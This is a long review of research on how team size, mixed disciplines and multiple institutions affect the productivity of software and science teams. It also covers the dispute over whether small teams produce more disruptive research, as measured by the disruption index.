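The evidence for gains in very small groups is mixed. Gote and colleagues found signs of a best team size on two of their eight measures, at 7 and 19 members, but the signs disappeared when they adjusted for how members worked together. According to Gut and Goldman, Murić and colleagues studied only projects with fewer than 20 contributors and found g above 1, with the advantage shrinking beyond ten people.

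Murić and colleagues also calculated an effective team size, which is lower when a few people do most of the work. Ten people who contribute equally have an effective size of ten. If one person does 91% of the work and nine others do 1% each, the effective size is only about 1.6. Projects with a smaller effective size were more productive. So extra people may help most when they contribute occasionally to work that a few people understand thoroughly, much as in Brooks's surgical team.

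### How much of the loss comes from coordination

If coordination causes the loss, the loss should be larger where people often have to work on each other's code. Scholtes and colleagues tested this in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* by linking two developers whenever one edited lines that the other had recently changed. Of the 58 projects they studied, productivity fell least in Specs, a collection of descriptions of more than 7,000 separate software libraries, each maintained by its own small team. Its developers rarely touched one another's work. Productivity fell most in ZF2, a framework for building websites, whose parts depend on one another and whose developers formed a dense network. Across all the projects, those with the steepest falls also tended to have the fastest growth in links per developer.

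Gote and colleagues report in *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks* that individual developers produce significantly less when they edit somebody else's code than when they edit their own. Understanding other people's code takes time, and so does making sure that a change doesn't break it.

These findings help to decide between the formulas for a standing group. If everyone had to spend 1% of the week on every colleague, total output would peak at about 50 people. But the total output of the larger open-source teams kept growing on average, though less than in proportion to their size. Gote and colleagues also found that developers in larger teams edit the code of more colleagues, but that this number levels off once a team has around 50 developers. Beyond that size, people seem to keep a limited number of contacts.

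With a fixed number of contacts, however, g would be 1, and the measured values are clearly lower. Even if contacts grew with the square root of headcount and each link took 1% of the week, the formula would give g of about 0.88 between 100 and 1,000 people. Communication between pairs therefore probably doesn't explain the whole loss, unless each link takes much more than 1% of the week. Some of the loss may come from social loafing, and some from the casual contributors whom popular projects attract. An employer's group of full-time specialists would not necessarily suffer the losses that casual contributors cause.

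### Teams with a payroll

Companies and agencies know who belongs to a project, so people are easier to count. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* reviews several studies of such teams. In 1996, Maxwell and colleagues examined 99 software projects at the European Space Agency and found that productivity fell significantly as teams grew. In 2011, Comstock and colleagues studied more than 4,000 industrial projects and concluded that doubling a team does not halve the time it needs. Both results suggest that g is below 1 in paid teams as well.

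Other industrial evidence is less clear. Lavazza and colleagues, whose work Gut and Goldman summarise, removed more than half the records from a large industrial data set because of poor quality. In most of the remaining data, they could not tell whether larger scale helped or hurt. Managers also tend to give the hardest projects to the largest teams, which would make those teams look less productive even if coordination took no effort. None of these studies assigned people to large and small teams at random.

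Maintenance is the main exception to the pattern of losses. Scholtes and colleagues cite research by Banker and Slaughter that found gains from larger scale there, because a team can handle several change requests in one batch. Specialists who check machine-made results might benefit similarly if many results use the same method, since they would have to learn it only once.

### A range for planning

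The main software estimates of g are as follows.

| Source and method | g | Output after doubling the team |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues, people active in the same five days | 1.33 | 2.5 times |
| Gote and colleagues, people and output over the same 42 weeks | 0.66–0.80 | 1.6–1.7 times |
| Gote and colleagues, adjusted for how members work together | 0.48–0.64 | 1.4–1.6 times |
| Scholtes and colleagues, commits in one week, people over 295 days | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
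| Scholtes and colleagues, changed text in one week, people over 295 days | 0.14 | 1.1 times |

A sensible starting assumption for a large group is 0.65 to 0.8, with 0.5 as a pessimistic case. The estimates near the bottom of the table depend heavily on counting people who had mostly stopped contributing. The figure of 1.33 describes short bursts of activity, mostly in small projects, and the same study found no such advantage in large ones.

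The appropriate value within that range depends on the kind of work. Separable work belongs near 1, and above 0.8 if its parts hardly interact. Examples are photographs that people classify alone and thousands of independent software libraries. Closely connected work such as ZF2 belongs near 0.5 or possibly lower. Planners should be especially wary of values above 1, because a group that gains from each new member at eight people may lose from each new member at 80.

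The data also come from a time when people wrote nearly all the code. Gut and Goldman mention commits by bots and AI agents as an unresolved problem for this kind of research. If one developer can submit the work of 20 agents, the number of commits is a poor measure of how much people can do together.

### From output to understanding

None of these studies measured how much a group understood. Developers can add code that passes every test while most of their colleagues have never read it, and a person can recognise a kudu in a photograph without being able to explain how it differs from a nyala. The species question in Gorongosa comes closest to measuring understanding because it tests whether people judge correctly, but it doesn't require anyone to combine different kinds of knowledge.

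In a direct test, groups of different sizes would study the same body of results. Members could consult one another, and would have to explain some of the results, apply them to new cases, find planted errors, and work out how a change in one part affects another. An experimenter could estimate g for understanding by varying both group size and the amount of material, and measuring how much each group could master to the same standard.

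That exponent could be higher than the one for code, because a specialist who finds a good explanation can teach it to a hundred colleagues in a single lecture. But it could also be lower. Two pieces of software can work together through an interface even if nobody knows how both work, whereas understanding how two results bear on each other requires people who can combine them. If any result may bear on any other, the number of such combinations grows roughly with the square of the number of results. For a closely connected subject, the range of 0.65 to 0.8 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

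## The extra cost of joining different fields and institutions

In the formulas for a standing group, every link takes the same share of the week, but in practice some links take more time than others. Two specialists in the same field can often settle a question in a few sentences because they use the same words and agree on what would count as an answer. Specialists from different fields must first work out both, so links between them take more time and more mistakes get through.

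People in different fields may misunderstand each other because they use the same word differently. A statistician calls an effect significant if chance alone would seldom produce it, even if it is tiny, but a doctor may think the word means the effect is large enough to help a patient. Fields also differ in the evidence they demand. A mathematician considers a question closed once there is a proof, whereas a biologist may not trust an experiment until another laboratory has repeated it. People in different fields also work for different rewards. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler point out in *Organization Theory and New Ways of Working in Science* (2011) that almost all universities organise incentives and authority by discipline. Interdisciplinary centres typically cannot hire tenure-track staff and depend on insecure funding. A chemist who spends two years helping economists may produce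 little that her own department values.

Suppose that a link within a field takes 1% of each person's week, as before, and a link between fields takes 3%. The 3% is illustrative. In a group of 12 with four people from each of three fields, everyone has three colleagues from their own field and eight from the others. Coordination then takes 3 × 1% + 8 × 3%, or 27% of each person's week, compared with 11% in a group of 12 from one field.

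| Group | Work done by 12 people | Work done by 24 people | Returns exponent g |
|---|---|---|---|
| One field | 10.7 | 18.5 | 0.79 |
| Three fields of equal size | 8.8 | 10.8 | 0.30 |

Doubling the single-field group adds the work of almost eight people, while doubling the mixed group adds the work of two. Output peaks at about 22 people in the mixed group and about 50 in the single-field group. This calculation leaves out the benefits of mixed groups, which people assemble because some problems need them.

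### Facts that only one member knows

Even when people take the time to talk, the important information may not come up. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 with groups of students who had to choose the best of several candidates for student president. In some groups, every member read the same full descriptions. In others, each member read only part of the information that favoured the best candidate, so a weaker one looked better to most of them. Together the members still had all the facts and could have identified the best candidate by pooling them, but most of these groups chose the weaker one.

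The students' recall before and after the discussion suggested that talking had preserved their distorted picture of the candidates. Stasser and Titus proposed that people in a discussion favour facts they all already know and facts that support what they already prefer.

Simple probability accounts for part of this. If each member who knows a fact has a chance p of mentioning it, a fact that m members know comes up with probability

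1 − (1 − p)^m

If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance of coming up, however large the group is. A fact that everyone knows has a 76% chance in a group of four and a 99% chance in a group of twelve. Adding people therefore makes common knowledge more likely to come up without helping to bring out what only one specialist knows. The specialist's knowledge may well become less likely to come up, since each person has less time to speak.

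Specialists from different fields have more unshared facts than specialists from the same field. This makes them worth bringing together, but their meetings can go wrong if someone leaves out a fact the others need. For example, a group may have to decide whether to approve a new drug. The chemist knows that the compound breaks down in sunlight, and the nurse knows that patients will keep it in clear plastic boxes on the windowsill. Neither fact is alarming by itself, but if either person doesn't mention theirs, the group will approve a drug that stops working within days.

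The experiment probably overstates the problem for real specialists. The students had no recognised specialities, so nobody had a reason to ask a particular student about sunlight.

### Knowing whom to ask

The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for a system in which people remember different things and also remember who knows what. A person in such a system can use far more knowledge than she has herself. For example, she only needs to know that a chemist in the group understands how compounds break down, which takes much less time than learning the chemistry.

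In 1991, Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond compared the memory of dating couples with that of pairs of strangers. The couples remembered more than the strangers when left to organise themselves, but less when each partner was told which topics to remember, apparently because the instructions clashed with a division of labour the couples already had. A manager who reorganises an experienced team can disrupt its division of labour in a similar way.

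In a 1995 study, Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote taught students to assemble a radio, some together with their future work group and others separately. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes. They had also learned which members were good at which part.

These were small laboratory tasks in which people could quickly see what their partners were good at. Judging expertise across fields is harder, because an outsider may not know enough to tell a real expert from someone who only sounds confident. Transactive memory also takes time to build and is easy to lose. When someone leaves, the group loses that person's knowledge, and everyone has to find out whom to ask instead. When someone joins, the newcomer and the rest of the group have to learn what each other knows.

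### Projects spread over several universities

The largest body of field evidence comes from projects funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied 491 of them in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*. Projects had better outcomes, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students, when their investigators coordinated more, especially by dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge to each other.

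Projects that involved more universities coordinated less and achieved less. Cummings and Kiesler used a mediation analysis, a statistical method for testing whether one factor accounts for the connection between two others, and concluded that insufficient coordination explained the worse results. This suggests that people at different universities can avoid much of the loss by coordinating more, although doing so takes time. It is also uncertain whether better coordination caused the better results, since investigators whose project is going well have more knowledge to pass on.

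An earlier study by Cummings and Kiesler (2005) covered a smaller set of NSF projects and separated the effect of universities from that of disciplines. Projects with more universities reported fewer good outcomes, but projects with more disciplines did no worse than the rest. Institutional boundaries may therefore be harder to work across than disciplinary ones.

Cummings and Kiesler (2011) give some mundane reasons why working across universities is harder. One university may teach in semesters and another in quarters, so their staff are busy at different times. One may require its technology transfer office to evaluate intellectual property, while the other doesn't. A researcher told them that accounting rules and legal barriers prevented anyone from moving equipment to a partner university that needed it for the same project. These obstacles are unrelated to understanding another field,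 and a group with a single employer avoids most of them.

A later study by Cummings and colleagues, *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (2013), compared the publications and citations of 549 research groups before their projects began with those five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each additional member contributed less if the group spanned more disciplines or institutions. The calculation with 1% and 3% links gives the same pattern, although the study did not measure link costs. The researchers also suspect that members of mixed groups identify less with the group and so are harder to motivate.

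This result partly qualifies the 2005 finding. Including several disciplines doesn't necessarily harm a project, but it can reduce how much the project gains from growing. A planner who uses a returns exponent measured in groups of similar people will expect too much from a large mixed group.

### Scientists who combine fields

The cost also shows up in individual careers. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, analysed about 32,000 articles by 854 scientists at research centres that universities run with industry. They scored each article for how far apart the fields in its reference list were:

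score = 1 − Σ s_ij p_i p_j

Here p_i is the share of references that belong to field i, and s_ij is the similarity of fields i and j, which depends on how often other papers cite the two together. Each field has a similarity of 1 with itself. If half of an article's references are to chemical engineering and half to civil engineering, and the two fields have a similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.1. If the second half were to anthropology instead, which has a similarity of zero with chemical engineering, the score would be 0.5.

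A scientist at the 20th percentile for combining distant fields published 26 articles and received 253 citations. One at the 80th percentile published 24 articles and received 297 citations, which is 8% fewer articles and 17% more citations. But publishing less also tends to reduce citations, and when Leahey and colleagues included this indirect effect, the overall effect on citations was slightly negative. Interdisciplinary work was also riskier, since its papers were more likely to be either very successful or hardly cited.

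The same people published less in years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so the difference does not simply reflect what kind of person chooses such work. Leahey and colleagues then looked for the source of the penalty, and several of their tests suggest that it lies in integration:

- Drawing on many fields did not reduce output unless the fields were far apart. Scientists who drew on a larger number of fields, regardless of distance, actually published more.
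- Scientists who wrote separate papers in different fields, without combining them in any one paper, also seemed to publish more, though this result is statistically weaker.
- The penalty was smaller for people who kept working with the same collaborators.
- It disappeared in fields where interdisciplinary work is common.

They also considered whether journals were to blame, since reviewers might dislike papers that don't fit their field. Among 711 articles in two journals, more interdisciplinary papers did not spend longer in review. Leahey (2017) discusses the final version of the study in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* and places the main obstacle in the early stages, when authors plan, coordinate and carry out the research.

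The direct evidence of communication problems is thin. In a survey covering 68 papers, interdisciplinary collaborators reported less clear and more difficult communication, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Much of the penalty may come from the effort of learning another field, which would remain even if collaborators communicated perfectly. Leahey also interviewed 18 established scholars who had trained in a second discipline, and her slides in *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research* report that they described this effort. One blamed slow publication on "trying to think through two separate disciplinary concerns".

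Two fewer articles is a modest loss, but the scientists in the sample were older and more productive than average, and many had chosen their own collaborators. A newly appointed group of strangers from distant fields might lose considerably more.

### What the extra cost can buy

Mixed groups would not be worth forming if they only produced the same work more slowly. Zheng, Li and Wang (2022), in *Expertise diversity of teams predicts originality and long-term impact*, looked for benefits in 23 million papers and 4 million patents. They calculated the distance between two researchers as √(2 − 2S), where S is the similarity of what each had published before they worked together. The distance ranges from zero for identical publication records to about 1.41 for records with nothing in common. A team's diversity is the average distance across all pairs of its members.

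Diverse teams scored higher on the disruption index. They had no citation advantage after two years, but a clear one later. Among papers with five or more authors, those by the most diverse fifth of teams averaged 31 citations after ten years, 41% more than those by the least diverse fifth. A group that judges diverse teams after a two-year grant may therefore conclude too early that they bring no benefit.

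The long-term advantage was consistent in the natural sciences, but insignificant and sometimes negative in engineering and mathematics. It was especially large for teams within a single institution or country. This fits the NSF studies, because such teams benefit from different expertise without having to coordinate different calendars and legal departments.

Citations cover only the work a team publishes. If diverse teams finished 71 papers for every 100 from similar teams, their 41% citation advantage would disappear. The penalty that Leahey and colleagues found is much smaller, but they studied different people and used a different measure. Citations can also be a poor guide to novelty. Wagner, Whetsell and Mukherjee (2018), in *International Research Collaboration*, analysed roughly 850,000 articles from 2005 and found that international papers combined earlier work in more conventional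 ways than other papers did. Yet international papers generally receive more citations. Wagner and colleagues suggest that authors in several countries reach a larger audience, and that the difficulty of working across borders, which they did not measure directly, may suppress novelty.

The results on originality also partly conflict. In the study by Risha and colleagues, teams of specialists were less disruptive the more fields they covered. Zheng and colleagues measured how far apart the members were, not how many fields they covered, so the findings could both be true if teams spanning two distant fields do better than teams spanning ten. The psychologists Elizabeth Mannix and Margaret Neale reviewed research on diversity more generally and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Diversity in Teams*, found "no consistent main effects". The results depended on the kind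 of diversity and on the conditions in which people worked.

A group trying to keep up with machine-made results often can't avoid mixing fields. If an AI system uses a technique from physics to solve a problem in biology, people need to know about both to understand the solution, even if a group of biologists would be easier to coordinate. The group can still choose how many fields to cover at once and whether everyone works at the same institution.

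### Reducing the cost

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a report on these problems in 2015, *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science*, and a successor in 2025. The 2015 report recommended that universities train research teams and their leaders, and that funders ask applicants to explain how they will work together and combine their disciplines. Much of the evidence for training came from teams outside research, such as military and health care teams, so the report called for researchers to adapt the training methods to science teams and test them there.

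Experiments support training together, but mainly for tasks like assembling a radio. The evidence for dividing responsibilities clearly and passing on knowledge comes from hundreds of real research projects, but it is only correlational, as is the evidence for keeping collaborators together. Pairs who work well together are more likely to write a second paper, so some of the advantage of repeat collaboration may come from unsuccessful pairs splitting up.

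The experiments on hidden information suggest an easy step that a group could try immediately. Before a discussion, each specialist writes down what they know that the others probably don't, and the chair goes through these notes before asking anyone for a verdict. A fact that only one person knows then has a much better than 30% chance of coming up, and it comes up before people have committed to an answer.

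### When integration exists only on paper

Large research consortia have to show their funders that the partners are working together. In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, Müller (2026) argues that consortia beyond a certain size, which he calls "Frankenstein consortia", mostly produce documents to show that they are collaborating. He bases the argument on almost four decades as an applicant, coordinator and evaluator, mainly in European programmes.

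Müller suggests that 5 to 10 partners can usually coordinate directly, and that 10 to 20 need formal structures. Between 20 and 35, direct integration becomes difficult, and beyond 35 it tends to exist only in documents. He presents these thresholds as a hypothesis and reports no data from which anyone could derive them. He points out that the number of possible links grows quickly as partners join, but it grows smoothly, which gives no reason to draw a line at 35 instead of 25 or 60. The right number would also depend on how many of the others each partner needs. Müller accepts that open networks can grow much larger, because their members choose what to take part in and do not have to produce a single integrated product.

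One measurement offers weak evidence for a limit near the bottom of his range. Santolini, Blondel and colleagues (2023), in *iGEM*, studied 2,406 teams, mostly of students, in an annual competition to engineer biological systems. Each team documents its project on a website, and sections rarely had more than eight contributors. Santolini and colleagues think this may keep coordination costs down. But the average team had only about seven people who edited the website at all, so most teams could hardly have exceeded eight. Students writing a web page are also a poor guide to how many institutions can run a project together.

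Müller's description of how integration fails is more useful than his thresholds. Large consortia divide their work into packages, each of which reports to a coordinator. The coordinator then combines the reports, and the partners may never need to discuss each other's results. Language models make this easier to hide, because they can turn incompatible positions into a smooth summary. Some warning signs are:

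- Meetings, minutes and coordinating staff increase faster than shared technical progress. Müller proposes tracking the ratio of coordinators to researchers, and the pages of minutes per research result.
- The consortium issues joint reports, but each result in them comes from one partner and would be the same if the others had never joined.
- Partners send information to the coordinator and seldom ask one another questions.
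- The same disagreement appears as an "ongoing discussion" in report after report.
- When one partner corrects a mistake, nobody else checks whether it affects their own work.

A reviewer can test for the last of these without reading any reports. She picks one partner's result and asks the others what they would need to change if it were wrong. If the parts depend on one another and only the coordinator can answer, the consortium has a single integrator, and if the coordinator can't answer either, it has none.

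## Choosing between one large team and many small ones

If nobody in a large consortium is combining its results, a funder could split it into small teams and lose very little. The funder could lose much more by splitting a team whose members do combine their knowledge, and so needs to know what large teams achieve that small ones do not. The best-known research on this question suggests that small teams more often open new directions, while large teams develop existing ideas. Other researchers have disputed this since 2024, and an October 2026 study reaches the opposite conclusion.

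### A score for breaking with earlier work

Most of the dispute concerns the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed in 2017. The formula for a paper's score is:

D = (n_i − n_j)/(n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one source, and n_k is the number that cite at least one source but not the paper. If n_i is 30, n_j is 10, and n_k is 60, D is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10 + 60), or 0.2.

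Scores range from −1 to 1. Researchers call a paper with a positive score disruptive, because most authors who cite it do not cite its sources. They call a paper with a negative score developmental or consolidating.

A paper with a low disruption score can still be important. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) compares two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One, by Per Bak and colleagues, proposed the theory of self-organised criticality, and later authors mostly cited it alone. The other reported an experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had already predicted. Later authors almost always cited it along with earlier work, so it scores as developmental, but it helped Wolfgang Ketterle win a Nobel Prize.

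### The case for small teams

Wu, Wang and Evans published the final version of their study in Nature in 2019. According to the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, it drew on 44 million articles, 5 million patents and 16 million software projects. They could score only some of the 65 million works they searched. In the preprint, a software project counts as citing another if one of its core members copied the other's code, and only 26,900 projects have any such links.

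In all three collections, disruption fell as teams grew from one member to fifty, by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one among the most disruptive 5%. Teams of ten wrote more of the highly cited papers and very few of the highly disruptive ones.

Small and large teams often do different kinds of work, which could explain the difference. Wu, Wang and Evans therefore compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, and used a hundred variables to describe the subject of each paper. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained. It also appeared in about 90% of disciplines. The main exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where people publish much of their work in conference proceedings that the database left out.

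Small teams also tended to cite older and less popular papers, while large teams cited recent successes. Small teams' papers more often went unnoticed for years before other researchers took them up.

### What a longer reference list does to the score

Large teams usually cite more sources, which lowers the score of a disruptive paper. Suppose the paper with a score of 0.2 cited only one source, and its authors now add a reference to a famous paper that 900 other papers cite, none of which cites theirs. The value of n_k rises from 60 to 960, and D falls from 0.2 to 0.02, although the paper's ideas and readers haven't changed.

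Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that growing reference lists distort comparisons of disruption scores over time and between teams. Articles in Nature averaged 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. To isolate the effect, the researchers used a change at the journal PNAS, which in 2011 introduced an online format for longer articles and handled submissions in both formats the same way. Over the next five years, the longer articles averaged 57 references and the others 41, but the two groups had similar numbers of authors and citations. The longer articles had disruption scores closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the entire difference.

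Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for the number of references and citations. Disruption now rose slightly with team size. Teams of 25 scored 0.09 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher than teams of 2.

They also object that the 2019 study relies mainly on percentile ranks. Most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past millions of others. A large fall in rank may therefore reflect a very small fall in score.

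### How long to wait before scoring a paper

Lingfei Wu, the first author of the original study, replied with two colleagues in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They list thirteen factors that the original study took into account, including field, topic, author and self-citation. The length of the reference list is not one of them, but the reply uses Petersen and colleagues' own models, which do adjust for it.

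Lin and colleagues mainly object that Petersen and colleagues counted citations for only five years. If papers by small teams take longer to find readers, a short citation window underestimates how disruptive they are. With a five-year window, Lin and colleagues also found that disruption rose with team size. When they used older papers and counted citations for ten years or more, disruption fell with team size again. They got the same reversal when they scored one set of papers from 2005 with both a short and a long window, so a change in the kinds of papers cannot explain it.

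### Trying 320 analyses

The two sides differed in many ways besides the citation window, including their databases and the factors they adjusted for. In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) tested how much these choices matter by running 320 analyses on the same papers. They covered every combination of five versions of the index, four citation windows, and four yes-or-no choices: whether to adjust for citations, adjust for references, exclude extreme cases, and compare each author only with himself or herself.

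About 69% of the analyses showed a statistically significant fall in disruption as teams grew, and 12% showed a significant rise. The results depended most on the version of the index, whether the analysis compared papers by the same author, and whether it adjusted for citations. The citation window made much less difference. On average, longer windows moved the estimates slightly in favour of large teams, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found.

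Leibel and Bornmann then kept the 60 analyses they considered most defensible. Each compares authors with themselves, adjusts for citations and uses a window of at least ten years. Disruption fell significantly with team size in 58 of them, which supports the original claim, but the effect is tiny. Going from two authors to seven lowers the score by about 5% of a standard deviation on average, and by about 8% in the analysis with the largest effect. By comparison, an author at the 90th percentile for disruption scores 30% of a standard deviation above the median author. Someone who wants disruptive research should therefore pay more attention to who they hire than to whether a team has two members or seven.

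The analyses cover 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, about 80% of them in biology and medicine. Leibel and Bornmann chose papers whose sources all appear in the database, which avoids errors from missing references but leaves out most of the social sciences and humanities. Few teams had more than about ten members, so the results are a poor guide to consortia of hundreds.

They could not settle whether to adjust for the number of references when comparing how disruptive small and large teams are. Small teams may have short reference lists because their ideas are new, in which case the adjustment hides part of their advantage. For example, the paper in which Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index, a popular measure of a scientist's output, has only six references, perhaps because there was little earlier work to cite. Large teams may also have long lists merely because more people add references,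 in which case leaving out the adjustment makes them look less disruptive than they are.

### The October 2026 reversal

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) treats longer reference lists mainly as a source of error. In its data on 47 million papers, the average disruption score falls steeply until a paper has about 30 references, then levels off near zero. The score follows much the same pattern in networks where the citations were shuffled at random, even though no paper in such a network can be truly disruptive.

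To remove the effect, they randomly deleted references from team papers until those papers had as many references as single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size. The result was the same for every citation window from two to thirty years, so the objection to short windows doesn't apply.

But the deletions can also hide a team's reliance on earlier work. If a team drew on 30 papers and the researchers delete 20 of them, a later paper that cites the team's paper and one of those 20 now appears to cite the team's paper alone. Single-author papers need no deletions, so their reliance on earlier work stays visible. Huang and Xie acknowledge that the deletions change which predecessors a paper appears to have, and they do not claim that the test shows what causes disruption.

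They also propose a new measure that compares a paper with one source at a time and averages the results. In the example with the added reference to a famous paper, the new paper still scores 0.2 against the original source, because 30 papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only the source. It scores about 0.04 against the famous paper, because 40 papers cite only the new paper and 900 cite only the famous one. The average is 0.12, whereas the standard index falls to 0.02. On this measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

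Huang and Xie tested both measures on papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs. A Nobel Prize-winning paper had a 98% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper on the new measure, but only a 73% chance on the standard index. Papers behind the journal Science's Breakthrough of the Year scored higher than ordinary papers on the standard index only 26% of the time.

This is a serious problem for the standard index if recognised breakthroughs are supposed to be disruptive. But the new measure may succeed because it favours highly cited papers, which prize-winning papers tend to be, rather than because it detects disruption. Suppose 100 later papers cite a source. If ten papers cite a new paper and one of them also cites the source, the new paper scores about 0.07. If 100 papers cite it and ten of them also cite the source, it scores about 0.42, even though 10%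 of the papers citing it also cite the source in both cases. Papers by larger teams also collect more citations, so the rise in scores with team size may partly reflect popularity.

It is still unclear whether larger teams are more or less disruptive than smaller ones. The best estimates suggest they are very slightly less disruptive if the standard index is valid, but they may be more disruptive if Huang and Xie are right that the index is seriously biased against papers with long reference lists. Either way, the 70% fall reported in the original study is a poor basis for deciding how large a team should be.

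### Whether collaboration matters more than size

Zheng and Hou (2025), in *Synergy, not size*, argue that the way people collaborate explains most of the connection between team size and disruption. They analysed 14 million papers from 19 disciplines and described the payoff from a team of g people as

R(g) = α × g^β × e^(−γ(g − 1))

In this formula, α sets the overall level, β describes how fast the benefits grow with team size, and γ describes how fast coordination costs grow. When β is larger than γ, the payoff is highest at a team size of β/γ. Based on the values of β and γ in each field, the best team size is between four and five people in geology, about five in materials science, and one in philosophy.

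Zheng and Hou infer these coordination costs from how common each team size is, rather than measuring them directly. They assume that scientists gradually settle on the sizes that benefit them most. Large teams are common in physics, so their method yields low coordination costs there. But physicists may form large teams because they have to share a particle accelerator, even if the work is hard to coordinate.

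Zheng and Hou report that this payoff, which they call synergy, accounts for 75–85% of the relationship between team size and disruption. But they calculate synergy from team size, so within each discipline all teams of the same size get the same value. The measure cannot distinguish five chemists who work well together from five who don't communicate. The result may therefore show only that the relationship between size and disruption is not a straight line. *Small teams disrupt?*, a blog post from July 2026, goes too far in concluding from the preprint that size was only a proxy for how a team combines its members' skills, though it does note that the preprint had not yet been peer reviewed.

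Other results in the preprint do concern the members of a team. Papers with exceptional researchers scored 561% higher on disruption. Disruption scores are usually close to zero, so such an increase can be small in absolute terms, such as a rise from 0.001 to 0.0066. More usefully, researchers with a record of breakthroughs tended to raise a team's score, while highly cited researchers tended to lower it. This fits Leibel and Bornmann's finding that authors differ from one another much more than small teams differ from large ones.

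### Has research become less disruptive?

If larger teams make research less disruptive, the growth of teams since the 1950s should have lowered disruption overall. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in Nature that average disruption had fallen in both the 45 million papers they scored from 1945 to 2010 and the 3.9 million patents they scored from 1976 to 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, so their share shrank as the total grew.

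In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) trace most of this decline to faulty records. If a database lists no sources for a paper, it can't count later citations of those sources, so n_j and n_k are both zero. A single citation then gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A fault in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this score from charts of the score distribution, although they still counted towards the averages.

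A few such papers can greatly change a field's average score. Suppose every paper's true disruption score is 0.01, but the database is missing the references for 20% of papers from 1950 and 2% of papers from 2010. The average would fall from about 0.21 to about 0.03 only because the records had improved.

When Holst and colleagues removed papers with a perfect score, the decline in papers almost disappeared, and the decline in patents became much smaller. They also checked the original documents for random samples of the works that supposedly had no references, and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have some.

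Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that a decline remains without these records. Using the data source their critics preferred and excluding all papers without references, they found that average disruption fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied their critics' regression model to the original data, the score for papers fell by 0.082, which is almost as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel Prize-winning one.

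They also found serious faults in the data that Holst and colleagues used for some of their tests, such as the inclusion of editorials, obituaries and children's books, which seldom have references. Web of Science, the database behind the original study, contains 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, and it recorded the references of 45 of those correctly. Faulty records therefore explain less of the original result than the 100-paper sample suggests.

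The reply makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to missing references. But excluding papers without references doesn't remove the effect of longer reference lists, and the 15.5-point figure is based on percentile ranks, which can make small changes look large. Petersen and colleagues adjusted for references and found no meaningful decline between 1995 and 2015, only a slight rise of about 0.06 of a standard deviation.

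*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 105 studies with evidence on the trend and reports that the large majority found a decline. Three of its five authors, Park, Leahey and Funk, have a stake in the answer. The paper explains how the studies were selected and lists exceptions, including fetal surgery and recent AI research, where disruption has increased. Wu, Wu and colleagues also object that the period Petersen and colleagues studied begins in 1995, after the steepest part of the decline.

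The studies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because twenty use the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph, and seven more use SciSciNet, which derives from it. These studies can therefore share the same errors. Evidence from other sources is more helpful. A study of the wording of US patents found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010, and the length of reference lists could not have caused that decline. The inventory also includes declines in car models, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints, but these are weak evidence about research teams.

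Some of the decline is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

### How much of the decline larger teams could explain

A rough upper estimate combines the effect per author with the growth of teams. Teams in science and engineering grew by an average of 1.6 authors between 1955 and 2000, so it is reasonable to assume they grew by two between 1945 and 2010. If scores followed a bell curve, a fall of 15.5 percentile points from the median would be about 0.4 of a standard deviation.

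| Estimate from Leibel and Bornmann | Effect of one more author, in standard deviations | Effect of two more authors | Share of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 60 preferred analyses | −0.009 | −0.018 | About 5% |
| Largest effect among the 60 | −0.015 | −0.031 | About 8% |
| Their version of the 2019 model | −0.024 | −0.048 | About 12% |

Real scores do not follow a bell curve, so these shares give only a rough order of magnitude. They could be higher in fields where teams grew faster. The average team in physics grew from 1.66 authors in 1960 to 7.95 in 2020, according to Zheng and Hou. That is about three times the increase assumed in the table, so larger teams could explain about three times as much of the decline in physics if disruption fell as far there as it did elsewhere. If Huang and Xie are right, larger teams explain none of the decline and may have slowed it.

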